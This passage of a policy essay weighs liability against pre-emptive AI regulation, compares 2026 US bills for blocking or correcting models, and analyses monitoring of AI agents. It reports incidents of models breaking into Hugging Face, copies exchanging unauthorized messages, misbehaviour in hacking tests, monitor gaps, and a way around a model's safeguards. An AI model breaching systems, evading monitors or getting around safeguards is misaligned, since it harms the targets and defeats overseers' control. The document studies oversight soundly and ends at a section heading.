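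Not all opponents reject new legislation. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Juan Londoño (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees room for a "light-touch" law that addresses the core concerns, partly because President Trump could veto anything heavier.

Vinals Musquera and Brennen (2026), in *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, report that studies of European technology rules give mixed support to the broader claim that regulation suppresses innovation. They find more consistent evidence that uncertainty about the rules discourages investment, especially by smaller firms. That is a reason to avoid bad or unstable rules, and a clear rule might do less harm than years of argument over whether to have one.

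### Resilience instead of restriction

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI is a general-purpose technology whose effects people can manage much as they managed those of earlier technologies. They recommend resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, as the main approach to catastrophic risk. They warn that drastic measures to control a hypothetical superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

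Kapoor and Narayanan developed the argument in May 2026 in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), Thompson had concluded that AI is not normal because it acquires dangerous abilities that even its developers do not foresee. He thought this could justify keeping some products off the market. Their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), compares such restrictions with the control of nuclear weapons. Nuclear controls were enormously costly but somewhat enforceable, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and rivals can match the best models within months. A government that wants more than a few months' protection must therefore keep extending its controls to downloadable models, online access and perhaps the movement of researchers.

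Resilience means strengthening possible targets instead of restricting AI models. For years, programmers have used automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download them, including criminals, but defenders had better access to their own systems and gained more. In biology, an attacker who gets good advice from a model still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Suppliers can screen orders for synthetic DNA, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI.

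The essay does not treat every government action as equally suspect. It uses three marks of an "extraordinary" intervention, and says that the more of them are present, the stronger the justification must be:

- it restricts conduct because of anticipated harm rather than demonstrated harm;
- it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm;
- it bypasses ordinary lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration.

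By this measure, the argument applies much more strongly to some controls than to others. An act of Congress requiring developers to contain models during hacking tests has none of the three marks, because the break-ins have already happened and the developers' own models carried them out. A power to block a model that a terrorist might use to make a pathogen has the first two. It would have all three if a president claimed it by emergency order.

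Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience also has several weaknesses. Schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended. Strengthening them takes money and cooperation among many agencies, and they say the federal government is bad at this kind of work. Anyone who opposes licensing because they consider officials incompetent cannot easily assume that the same officials will protect thousands of hospitals. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that early testing of models, done well, could give defenders useful time to prepare, so a modest restriction and resilience could work together. But the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that the two may also compete, because efforts to keep models from bad actors can divert money and political attention from repairing vulnerable systems.

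The incidents of 2026 led Kapoor and Narayanan to revise their position. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they admit that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test models, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly hacking ability could improve. They now want standards for how AI companies govern themselves, and they want policymakers to make clear that the companies are liable for what their agents do. They also say that methods for controlling agents will not keep up with the agents without more investment.

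They kept the framework and think the incidents support their "continuity hypothesis", because the misbehavior became widely known while the models were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their tracks. This is reasonable evidence, but it has a selection problem because people can discuss only the incidents that someone has discovered, and Anthropic took seven months to find one of its own. Narayanan (2026) says in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds unless a discontinuity occurs, for example through AI systems that improve themselves. Anyone who expects such a discontinuity soon has little reason to wait for small accidents as a warning.

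### Shavell's four tests

Liability is the main alternative to pre-emptive control, and in principle it avoids the knowledge problem. A company that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to look for the best precautions itself, using information that no regulator has. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, set out when liability works better than regulation in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (working paper 1983, journal publication 1984). He argued that it depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

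A frontier developer usually has the advantage in knowledge because it has the model, the records of what the model did and the engineers who built it. But intelligence agencies know more about which groups are trying to obtain pathogens. A company may also fail to act on what its employees know. An OpenAI team noticed the unauthorized messages seven weeks before the company discovered the breach.

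Liability fails for the largest risks because companies cannot pay for all the damage. Economists call such companies judgment-proof. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could halve a 1 percent yearly chance of causing a disaster. If the disaster would cost $100 billion, the precaution would save an average of $500 million a year, and the company would have a reason to spend up to that amount because it would have to pay for all the damage. If the disaster would cost $10 trillion, the precaution would be worth $50 billion a year to society but only $5 billion a year to the company, which cannot lose more than the $1 trillion it has. A start-up worth $2 billion would have a reason to spend only $10 million a year.

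A developer's chance of escaping a lawsuit depends on the kind of harm. The Hugging Face breach was easy to trace, and in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) list inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. They warn that calling the models "rogue" could help the company's defense by drawing attention away from managers' decisions. After a biological attack, by contrast, victims might have to prove that a model's advice made a difference to an attacker who also had textbooks and a laboratory. If only half of such harms led to a successful suit, the $5 billion incentive would fall to $2.5 billion. Courts could normally correct for this by doubling the damages, but not when the company already cannot pay.

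Liability law for AI agents is also unsettled. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) finds essential gaps in it, especially for model developers. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) is more hopeful that liability can work but thinks the law must change first.

Liability costs less to administer than regulation, because courts act only when someone has suffered harm, while a regulator must check careful companies as well as careless ones. This is a strong reason to prefer liability for everyday harms. It matters less for catastrophic risks from frontier models, because few companies would need checking and the possible losses are very large.

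Shavell concluded that liability is suited to ordinary accidents, while activities that pose serious hazards to health or the environment need direct constraints. A frontier developer can cause both kinds of harm. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), he found that combining liability and regulation is generally better than relying on either alone. A rule sets a minimum that applies even to a company that could never pay damages, and the fear of damages encourages companies to do more than the rule requires when they know of dangers the regulator has missed. This result comes from an economic model, not evidence about AI, but it undermines the idea that lawmakers must choose between the two.

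### Making liability stronger

Voluntary safety standards may already have more legal force than they appear to. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, not only by what is customary. In a 1932 case, a court found that operating a tugboat without a working radio receiver fell short of the required care, even though most tugboats had none, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. A court could similarly ask why an AI developer ignored a cheap precaution in the voluntary risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. The company would then face pressure to follow the framework without any new statute.

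The pressure that liability puts on a company depends on a victim who can sue and a company that can pay, so it is weakest for a catastrophe. Kierans and colleagues draw on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the US nuclear industry's liability at the insurance available to it. They note that the cap limits what victims can collect but not the damage. They do not treat liability as a complete substitute for oversight, and suggest that AI developers could receive a similar cap if a federal body certifies their safety practices.

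Insurance could help with losses too large for a company to pay. An insurer has its own money at stake, so it has reason to charge careless developers more or refuse to cover them. But insurers have no record of AI catastrophes on which to base their prices. A law requiring developers to buy insurance before training or releasing a model would also be a pre-emptive control, with insurers deciding which developers could proceed.

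Some legal scholars would let courts charge a company for the risk it took as well as the harm it caused. If an accident did $10 million of damage but had a one in 10,000 chance of becoming a $10 trillion disaster, the court could add $1 billion to the damages. The company would pay while it was still solvent. However, a judge or jury would have to estimate the probability of the disaster, and if the knowledge problem objection is right, officials cannot estimate such probabilities well.

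Criminal law is another option. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) proposes a new corporate offense for preventable harm caused by AI agents. A conviction would carry a stigma that damages do not, but the company still could not pay a fine larger than its assets. Only penalties on individual executives would avoid that limit.

### Whether early rules would have missed

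Amodei's concession about 2023 and 2024, which opponents can now cite, is narrower than their claim that early rules would have aimed at the wrong risks. Anthropic already had the broad dangers in mind and lacked only the detail. Early lawmakers might well have identified those dangers but still required the wrong tests.

Lawmakers could have written a general duty to contain and monitor models during tests without foreseeing that copies of a model would find a way to exchange messages. Kapoor and Narayanan say that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. They had themselves overlooked the dangers of development and testing, so ignorance about the future misled people who expected little trouble as well as those who expected a great deal.

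Amodei's concession is also weak evidence about what an early law would have done, because nobody can observe its effects and his company would have had to obey it. It is better evidence that detailed technical tests were not feasible in 2023.

### Which objections better drafting can answer

However well it is drafted, a pre-emptive rule acts on a forecast. Some of the models it restricts would have done no harm, and some of the companies it burdens will never have an accident. The consequences of a mistake vary greatly. An unnecessary reporting duty creates needless paperwork, while wrongly blocking a model could deprive people of a useful product for months. Competition from China is another objection to any rule that binds only domestic developers, though its strength depends on how much the rule slows them down.

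Other objections apply mainly to badly designed rules. Congress could let an agency set and update the technical tests, and could make the law expire unless renewed. Thresholds can spare small companies some of the compliance costs that would otherwise entrench large ones. Independent funding and limits on staff moving to the industry can reduce, but not eliminate, the risk that a regulator serves the companies it oversees. Kapoor and Narayanan's objection that rivals soon match any restricted model is strong against controls on release, but it does not apply to a rule about containing models during tests.

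Arbitrary power is also a design problem, and it can arise without any AI safety statute. On June 12, 2026, the federal government used its export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Two days later, Thierer and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, another critic of AI licensing, warned in *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* (2026) that the country might be heading for "something far worse" than a licensing agency. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality, so it had to withdraw the models everywhere, according to *Leviathan Waking*, an essay by the policy analyst Dean Ball. Ball complained that there was no text or policy to analyze. A statute with written criteria, public reasons and a right of appeal would answer much of that complaint, but only if Congress also stopped officials from using export controls to bypass the statute.

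## How much power the government should have to block a model

The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models shows that officials can already stop a model without a safety statute. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports Anthropic's account that the government acted because Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which let the model find software flaws and show how to exploit them. The government acted without a published standard, and the Commerce Department lifted the controls later that month.

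Supporters of compulsory controls mostly want a more orderly process, but they disagree about who should be able to block a model, what they must show to do so and how long the block should last. Their proposals range from compulsory tests with no veto to a ban on every release the government has not approved.

The proposals would handle the following case very differently. Suppose a very large developer plans to release a model on March 15. On March 1 its outside auditor concludes that the safeguards against biological misuse are inadequate, because a patient user can get around them in an afternoon. Nobody knows of any group planning an attack. The company could fix the problem in six weeks but would rather launch on time.

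### Compulsory tests without a veto

OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, published in June 2026, would require testing but would not let the government block a release. Its main requirements are evaluations for severe risks, transparency reports that outsiders can compare, third-party audits and a "procurement gate", which sets a condition on what the government buys.

The argument for stopping there is that information alone can put some pressure on a company, and officials cannot easily abuse a power they do not have. In the example, the company could launch on March 15 whatever the auditor found. But federal agencies might decline to buy the model, and other customers might wait for the fix. If someone later misused the model, a victim's lawyer could use the audit to show that the company knew about the flaw. These pressures are weakest for a company that sells mainly to private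 customers and expects to be able to afford any lawsuit.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, objects that the blueprint's most important requirements rely on methods that do not yet exist. This problem affects every proposal in this section, and it gets worse as the government's power increases. A poor test could do much more harm if it decides whether a company may sell its product than if it only produces a misleading report.

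By September, OpenAI had made larger commitments about its own conduct. It had tightened its internal monitoring after the Hugging Face breach and signed the White House Accord, which includes a pledge to hire an external auditor, but neither step gave the government the power to block a model.

A 2025 Senate bill goes slightly further than the blueprint. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act that September. It would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy and bar developers from releasing an advanced model unless they take part, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day. But a developer that cooperated fully could still release a model that did badly in testing. The department would also have to give Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which might lead to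 a stronger power later.

### A court order

Under Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on October 16, 2026, the Commerce Department could block a model only by proving to a federal court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026) describes the terms in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. The department would have to make its own detailed case, separate from anything the outside evaluator had said. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. It would also have to consider how much a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public.

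This design's advantage is that a judge does not answer to the president. A company that lost two models to an export-control order has an obvious reason to want that protection, and Hashim thinks the draft reflects that motive. He quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who believes Anthropic worries more about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about whether the government can enforce them against everyone. Even if that is right, it does not make the design bad, because every developer would have the same protection.

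American antitrust officials already work in a similar way. They normally have to ask a federal court to block a merger. But companies planning a large merger must first notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days, which gives officials time to investigate. Without such a waiting period, the Commerce Department in the example would have two weeks to study the model, write its case and win a ruling. Even with more time, it would probably lose, because no attack is imminent.

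In June, Amodei had proposed a broader power than this, which would let the government block a model that posed an "unacceptable" risk. A model whose biological safeguards fail in an afternoon could easily count as an unacceptable risk, but probably not as an "imminent" one.

Critics said the draft could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. They pointed mainly to a provision meant to prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said the provision would probably make a court order against a frontier model harder to get than under existing law. He also noted that the draft requires the court to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from failing to block it. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for what counts as a safe model,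 so Congress would have to pass another law to tighten the rules.

It is unclear how much power the states would lose at first, because the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois do not let anyone block a model on safety grounds, and a state judge would have to rely on some more general law. The larger loss would come later, since no state could respond to a worse incident by creating a power to block models.

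Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He also suggested that future policy proposals would address some other complaints. A careful revision could answer Calvin's point about state courts, but it would not by itself change what the Commerce Department has to prove. Hashim is generally scathing about the draft but says its provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research are better than the FRONTIER Act's.

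### Emergency orders by the secretary of commerce

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let an official act first and defend the decision afterwards. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill in July. In a press release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters, another supporter, praises it for setting uniform safety standards in place of separate state rules. The secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The procedure has six steps:

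1. The largest developers must hire an auditor that the government has licensed. If the auditor determines that a model's protections fall short in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can also act without a referral.
2. The secretary may issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The developer must first get notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard, unless the secretary explains in writing that the danger leaves no time. The order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts at most 45 days.
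3. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must hold it and reach a decision within 30 days of the request. The secretary has to share the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it.
4. The secretary may then replace the provisional order with a final one, which requires a written finding with facts and reasons. If the developer asked for a hearing, the secretary has at most seven days after deciding it to do so, or the provisional order lapses. A final order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it any number of times, but only by making a new finding on the facts at that time.
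5. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and then appeal. The order stays in force meanwhile unless the court suspends it. The court can overturn the order if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, but it does not decide afresh whether the model is dangerous.
6. The secretary must lift the order once the developer meets the conditions written into it, or once the imminent risk has passed. A developer that applies for this must get an answer within 14 days.

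A provisional order and one final order could together keep a model off the market for 135 days. That is a long time in an industry where, as Kapoor and Narayanan argue, rivals can match the best models within months.

The secretary could block only certain users, certain uses or access without a stated safeguard, rather than the whole model. In the example, an order might suspend only the model's answers on advanced biology. An order could also cover development and internal use, so in principle it could have stopped OpenAI from running the research model that broke into Hugging Face, if the secretary had known about the danger in time.

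Anyone who violates an order would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million for each day of the violation. A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so it might decide the fine is worth paying. The criminal penalty is harder to dismiss, because a person who willfully violates an order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

The developer's protections are weakest at the start. No court could review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. If the secretary let the provisional order lapse after 45 days, the developer might never get ordinary court review of it. The hearing would take place inside the Commerce Department, before the secretary or an officer the secretary chooses. The bill does not define "adequate evidence", but federal contracting rules use the phrase for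 an undemanding test, enough information to support a reasonable belief.

The bill would bar the secretary from issuing a second provisional order against the same activity unless the facts were materially different. Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days. The bill requires the secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones, so the public might not learn of a short suspension from the government.

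The bill would also partly limit the use of export controls to block a model. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, no federal official could restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk except as the bill provides. The bill text applies this rule to the president too, and lets a developer sue over any restriction that breaks it. But the rule covers only imminent catastrophic risk, so an official who called a danger serious but not imminent, or who cited foreign access to the model, could argue that export-control law still applied. An official might then find it easier to act against a lesser danger than a greater one.

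### What "imminent" would mean

Whether the secretary could act in the example depends on how the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk, which is "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk, as in the state laws, need only be "foreseeable and material". Read literally, the definition covers a risk that is already present, even if no attack is under way. A model about to go on sale with weak biological safeguards may already carry a foreseeable and material risk that someone will use it to kill more than 50 people. On that reading, the secretary could act on March 1.

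A good argument against this reading is that "imminent" usually means the harm itself is close. If every existing risk counted as imminent, the word would add almost nothing to the definition of catastrophic risk, and courts generally avoid interpretations that make a word redundant. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, they also do not have to accept an agency's view of what its statute means.

The secretary could still act on the broad reading for a while, because no court could review a provisional order on this point. Suppose the secretary gave notice on March 1, the company refused to wait and the secretary issued the order on March 3. The order could last until April 17. The company needs six weeks for the fix and would finish on about April 12 if it started on March 1, so a legally doubtful order might last long enough to achieve what its supporters wanted. The lack of review would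 also help a secretary who wanted to punish a company for some other reason.

If the secretary adopted the narrow reading, the company could launch on time. If the auditor sends its report to the company and the Commerce Department on March 1, the company's written response is due by March 15, which is launch day. The auditor then has until March 22 to say whether the planned corrections are adequate. The company's full report to the department and a public summary of the audit are due by March 31, when the model would have been on sale for 16 days.

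The July text also does not clearly require the company to make the corrections. The company must report what it has done or intends to do, and it can be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to report. But a company that reported on time and corrected too little would not obviously be breaking that part of the law.

Another route depends on the company's own promises. The bill requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, and the US attorney general could ask a court to enforce this. Suppose the company has promised in its framework not to release a model until its biological safeguards withstand expert attack. Launching on March 15 would break that promise, and a judge could order the company to comply without proof that harm was imminent. The Commerce Department could also set minimum requirements for frameworks, which would make it harder for companies to write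 vague promises. The bill could therefore be used to block a release, but how effectively would depend on the department's rules and the wording of each company's framework.

### Two other emergency powers

An order to shut down a model is useless if the developer cannot carry it out. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would therefore require certain companies to maintain the technical ability to shut their systems down. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) adds that developers must be able to slow or suspend them. The secretary of homeland security could order any of these steps after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026.

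Lieu argues that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure", and that the government now has no option between doing nothing and a shutdown that the whole world would notice. He wants officials to restrict a model first and shut it down only if nothing less will work. Under his proposal, a company without a working switch could pay up to $2 million a day, and one that defied a shutdown order could pay up to $20 million a day, twice the maximum in the FRONTIER Act.

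The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, would decide which companies, models and incidents the bill covers, so whether it covers this example depends on rules that nobody has written yet. Roll Call describes the power as one for certain emergencies, such as a loss of control, and an unreleased model with weak safeguards does not fit that description well. The bill would be more useful if the model launched and an attacker began to use it.

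The SAFE AI Act has sponsors in both parties but no published text yet. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline on November 19, 2026. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and a "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Maloy, a Utah Republican, said developers should be able to show they have "done their homework" before a system goes into wide use. Her principle would support stopping the launch in the example, but the emergency authority probably would not apply because the danger, though serious, is not immediate.

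However, the SAFE AI Act would let states adopt stronger protections. A state could let its own officials hold back a model until the developer fixed a known flaw, something Anthropic's draft was written to prevent.

### Orders to correct a specific failing

Representative Trahan's revisions to the FRONTIER Act, dated November 19, 2026, would add the power to order a developer to correct specific failings. This power is the one most clearly needed in the example, where the auditor has found a definite fault, the company knows how to fix it, and the only dispute is whether it must do so before launch.

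A correction order is easier to justify than an emergency order, because officials would have to show that the safeguard is inadequate but would not have to predict an attack. It also restricts the company less, since the company can resume the release as soon as it makes the repair. And it is harder to use as a pretext, because an official has to name the fault and outside experts can check whether it exists.

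The effect of an order to fix a model's safeguards would depend on its deadline. If an order on March 5 gave the company 60 days, the company could still start selling the model on March 15 and leave the flaw in place until early May. To protect people in the meantime, the order would have to forbid release until the company finished the repair, which would make it a temporary veto. Forbidding release matters most for a model that people can download, because a later repair would not reach the copies they already have.

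An official could also abuse the power by finding one fault after another. A fair procedure would probably need a single list of faults, a deadline for the government to check the repairs, and a court that can hear an appeal before the delay makes it pointless.

### Approval before release

Under U.S. drug regulation, a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, and the company must supply the evidence that the drug is safe and effective. If the agency does nothing, the drug stays off the market. Under every other proposal described here, a model that has been through any required tests goes on sale unless an official acts in time to block it.

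In the example, an AI regulator with this power would not have to hurry, and nobody would need to argue about what "imminent" means. The regulator could withhold approval on March 15, and the company could not launch the model until it had repaired the safeguards and shown that the repair worked.

Requiring approval before release also delays safe models. Suppose a regulator reviews 20 models a year, taking 60 days over each, and one has a dangerous flaw. The public is protected from that model but waits two months for each of the other 19. Whether the delay is justified depends on how bad the flaw is and whether the regulator would find it. Officials must also set a standard for approval, and the bias toward delay that critics see in drug approval could lead them to make it too strict.

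In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues suggested licensing as a possible way to enforce standards. Amodei's comparison with aircraft certification suggests a similar approach. A bill in the previous U.S. Congress would have created a dedicated AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, certain computer chips and rented computing infrastructure.

Drug law also has a milder form of approval. A company that wants to test a new drug on people submits its plans and may generally begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. A similar rule for AI would give officials time to read an audit before launch, but a slow or understaffed office could not delay a model just by failing to answer. In the example, the company would have had to file its plans by mid-February, and the regulator could have objected when the auditor reported on March 1.

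### Where the proposals stand

Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December 2026. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and to add rules on containing models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but that none had reached the floor by September 17. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

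| Proposal | Status | Who could act before March 15 | Likely effect in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | Company proposal | No one could block the model | Launch goes ahead; buyers may hesitate |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Introduced September 2025 | Department of Energy, if the company avoided testing | Launch goes ahead if the company took part |
| Anthropic's draft | Leaked October 2026; company promises changes | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions | Petition probably fails |
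| FRONTIER Act, July text | Introduced July 2026 | Secretary of commerce; a court, if the company breaks its own framework | Delay of up to 45 days on a broad reading of "imminent"; otherwise probably none |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced July 2026 | Secretary of homeland security, if future rules cover the case | Probably none before launch |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline, November 2026 | Depends on the bill text; states could go further | Probably none under the federal emergency power |
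| Trahan's revisions | Proposed November 2026 | Officials empowered to order corrections | Company must fix the flaw; launch waits only if the order requires it |
| Approval before release | No current bill among those described here | The regulator | Launch waits for the fix |

### Why require an imminent danger at all

Anthropic's draft, the FRONTIER Act's emergency power and the SAFE AI Act outline all let the government stop a model only when the danger is imminent. This limit is hard to defend on expected costs alone. With the earlier illustrative figures of $5 billion for a delay and $10 trillion for a disaster, a delay is worthwhile if it has more than a one in 2,000 chance of preventing the disaster. A danger can easily pass that test without being imminent. Officials may also get no warning of a biological attack, because the attacker could prepare in secret for months after getting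 the model's help.

The better defense of the imminence requirement is that it limits officials. Almost any powerful model carries some chance of disaster, so an official who could act on small chances could block almost any company, including one that had offended the president. The requirement rules out most of those orders, but it also rules out the order in the example, where the evidence is good and the remedy would impose little burden.

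A law could restrain officials differently, by requiring strong proof of a specific fault instead of proof that harm is near. An auditor can demonstrate that a safeguard fails, and the company can try to show that it does not, but neither can demonstrate when a terrorist will strike. The July version of the FRONTIER Act already has most of the provisions this requires, including licensed auditors, written findings, time limits and an expedited court. It lacks a clear duty to fix the fault before launch and a way for the company to reach a judge within the first 45 days.

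## Continuous supervision and real-time monitoring

Officials can use an emergency power only against a danger they know about. OpenAI staff saw warning signs seven weeks before the company discovered the Hugging Face breach. Advocates of continuous oversight want someone to notice such signs and alert a person who can act on them before the damage occurs.

They doubt that a yearly audit could do this. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, point out that developers keep changing which models their staff use, what tools those models have and how the company monitors them. If a company changes its monitoring every week, an auditor who tests it once a year has tested one version in 52. The auditor can also check how the company approves each change, but this gives some evidence about the other 51 versions only if staff follow the procedure after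 the auditor leaves.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing a finished model just before release would not have caught the Hugging Face breach either. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published the day before the company disclosed the breach, describes a related failure. OpenAI had let some staff use a model built for long tasks, and the model misbehaved in ways the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access and added monitoring.

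### Who sees what, and how quickly

People use the phrase "real-time oversight" for three quite different arrangements.

| Arrangement | What data | Who sees it | How fast | Who can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer monitors its models' actions | Instructions, commands, results and often the model's written reasoning | The developer's software, then its staff | Seconds if software checks actions first; hours or days if staff review records later | Software can stop a session; staff can suspend the model |
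| Assessors or officials work inside the company | Monitoring systems, logs, unreleased models, documents and conversations with staff | Independent evaluators or government examiners | Usually days or weeks | Assessors can only report what they find; officials can use whatever powers the law gives them |
| Someone monitors computing hardware | Number and location of chips, power use and rough type of work | Data-center operators or government inspectors | Continuous for meters and cameras; months for inspections | Whoever can switch off the chips |

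Only the developer's own software is fast enough to stop an attack in progress. Assessors and officials can find out whether that software works, and hardware monitoring can reveal a large computing project that nobody declared.

### Developers monitoring their own models

An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands and using other software, leaves a record of what it does. Monitoring software, often another AI model, checks the record for signs of harm and passes suspicious cases to a stronger model or a person. It can check each action before it takes effect or the whole session afterwards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes both methods. Filters on the company's released models block prohibited hacking in real time, while the company checks most of its staff's use of agents afterwards.

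OpenAI wants the law to make monitoring compulsory. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), wrote on September 9 in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that developers should have to monitor their models for misaligned behavior and show that effective safeguards are in place. He defines misaligned behavior as pursuing an objective in ways that violate human intent or cross set boundaries. He would also require developers to warn any organization whose security their models breached during development or testing, if the models reached protected systems or data. This would fill a gap in the state laws, which usually don't require developers to report a break-in that hurts nobody.

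The duty would require little change from OpenAI, which already monitors every full session of its Astra model, including the model's reasoning. It would mainly affect companies that monitor less. How strict the duty is would depend largely on what counts as "effective", because Lehane doesn't specify a minimum catch rate or a deadline for reviewing an alarm.

A company can monitor nearly all of its traffic and still miss dangerous activity. As Charnock and colleagues note, OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1 percent of its internal traffic went unmonitored, yet its checks on models' reasoning did not run on the hacking tests that led to the breach. A law requiring a company to monitor 99.9 percent of its traffic would have left the same gap. A better law would list the activities that a company must always monitor, starting with tests of dangerous abilities.

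Monitors also vary in accuracy. Anthropic has reported catch rates above 80 percent for its monitors. In experiments by METR, an independent evaluation group, the average catch rate rose from 52 to 80 percent when monitors could read a model's reasoning as well as its actions. Monitors may still miss anything a model does not reveal.

### The false-alarm problem

A very accurate monitor can still overwhelm its reviewers with false alarms. As an illustration, suppose people run 100 million agent sessions a day on a company's models, and 100 of them are seriously harmful. The monitor catches 95 percent of the harmful sessions, a higher rate than the ones above, and flags only 0.1 percent of the harmless ones.

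The monitor raises 95 true alarms and about 100,000 false ones, so a reviewer who opens an alarm at random has about a 1 in 1,050 chance of finding real harm. There are a million harmless sessions for every harmful one, so even an error rate of 1 in 1,000 produces far more false alarms than true ones.

The usual remedy is to run a second, more expensive check on only the flagged sessions. Suppose it also catches 95 percent of the harmful sessions among them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones.

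| | Harmful sessions caught, out of 100 | False alarms a day | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | 95 | About 100,000 | 1 in 1,050 |
| Both checks | About 90 | About 1,000 | 1 in 12 |

If a person needs ten minutes to review an alarm, the first check alone creates nearly 17,000 hours of work a day. At six hours of reviewing per shift, the company would need about 2,800 reviewers on duty each day. With both checks, the work falls to about 180 hours, or 30 reviewers, which a large developer could easily afford. Using both checks would, however, miss about five more harmful sessions each day than using the first alone.

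An alarm would arrive every 79 seconds on average, day and night, so some reviewers would have to work outside office hours. The software could pause each suspicious session until its review was finished. About 1,000 harmless users a day would then wait for a person, and another 99,000 would wait only for the second check.

This calculation assumes that the second check does not repeat the first one's mistakes. It might repeat them, because the harmless sessions that the first monitor wrongly flags are the ones that look most like attacks, such as a session in which a security engineer tests her own company's defenses. If the second check also flagged 20 percent of these sessions, reviewers would face 20,000 false alarms a day and the company would need more than 550 people on duty.

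Monitoring is much easier where harm is more common. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 hacking tests and its models do something seriously harmful in ten of them. The first monitor would raise nine or ten true alarms and about ten false ones, so about half of its alarms would be real even without a second check. AISI found that misbehavior in such tests can be even more common. A duty to monitor tests and internal use is therefore cheaper and more reliable than a duty to monitor every customer, and it would have covered the incidents of 2026.

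### Assessors inside the company

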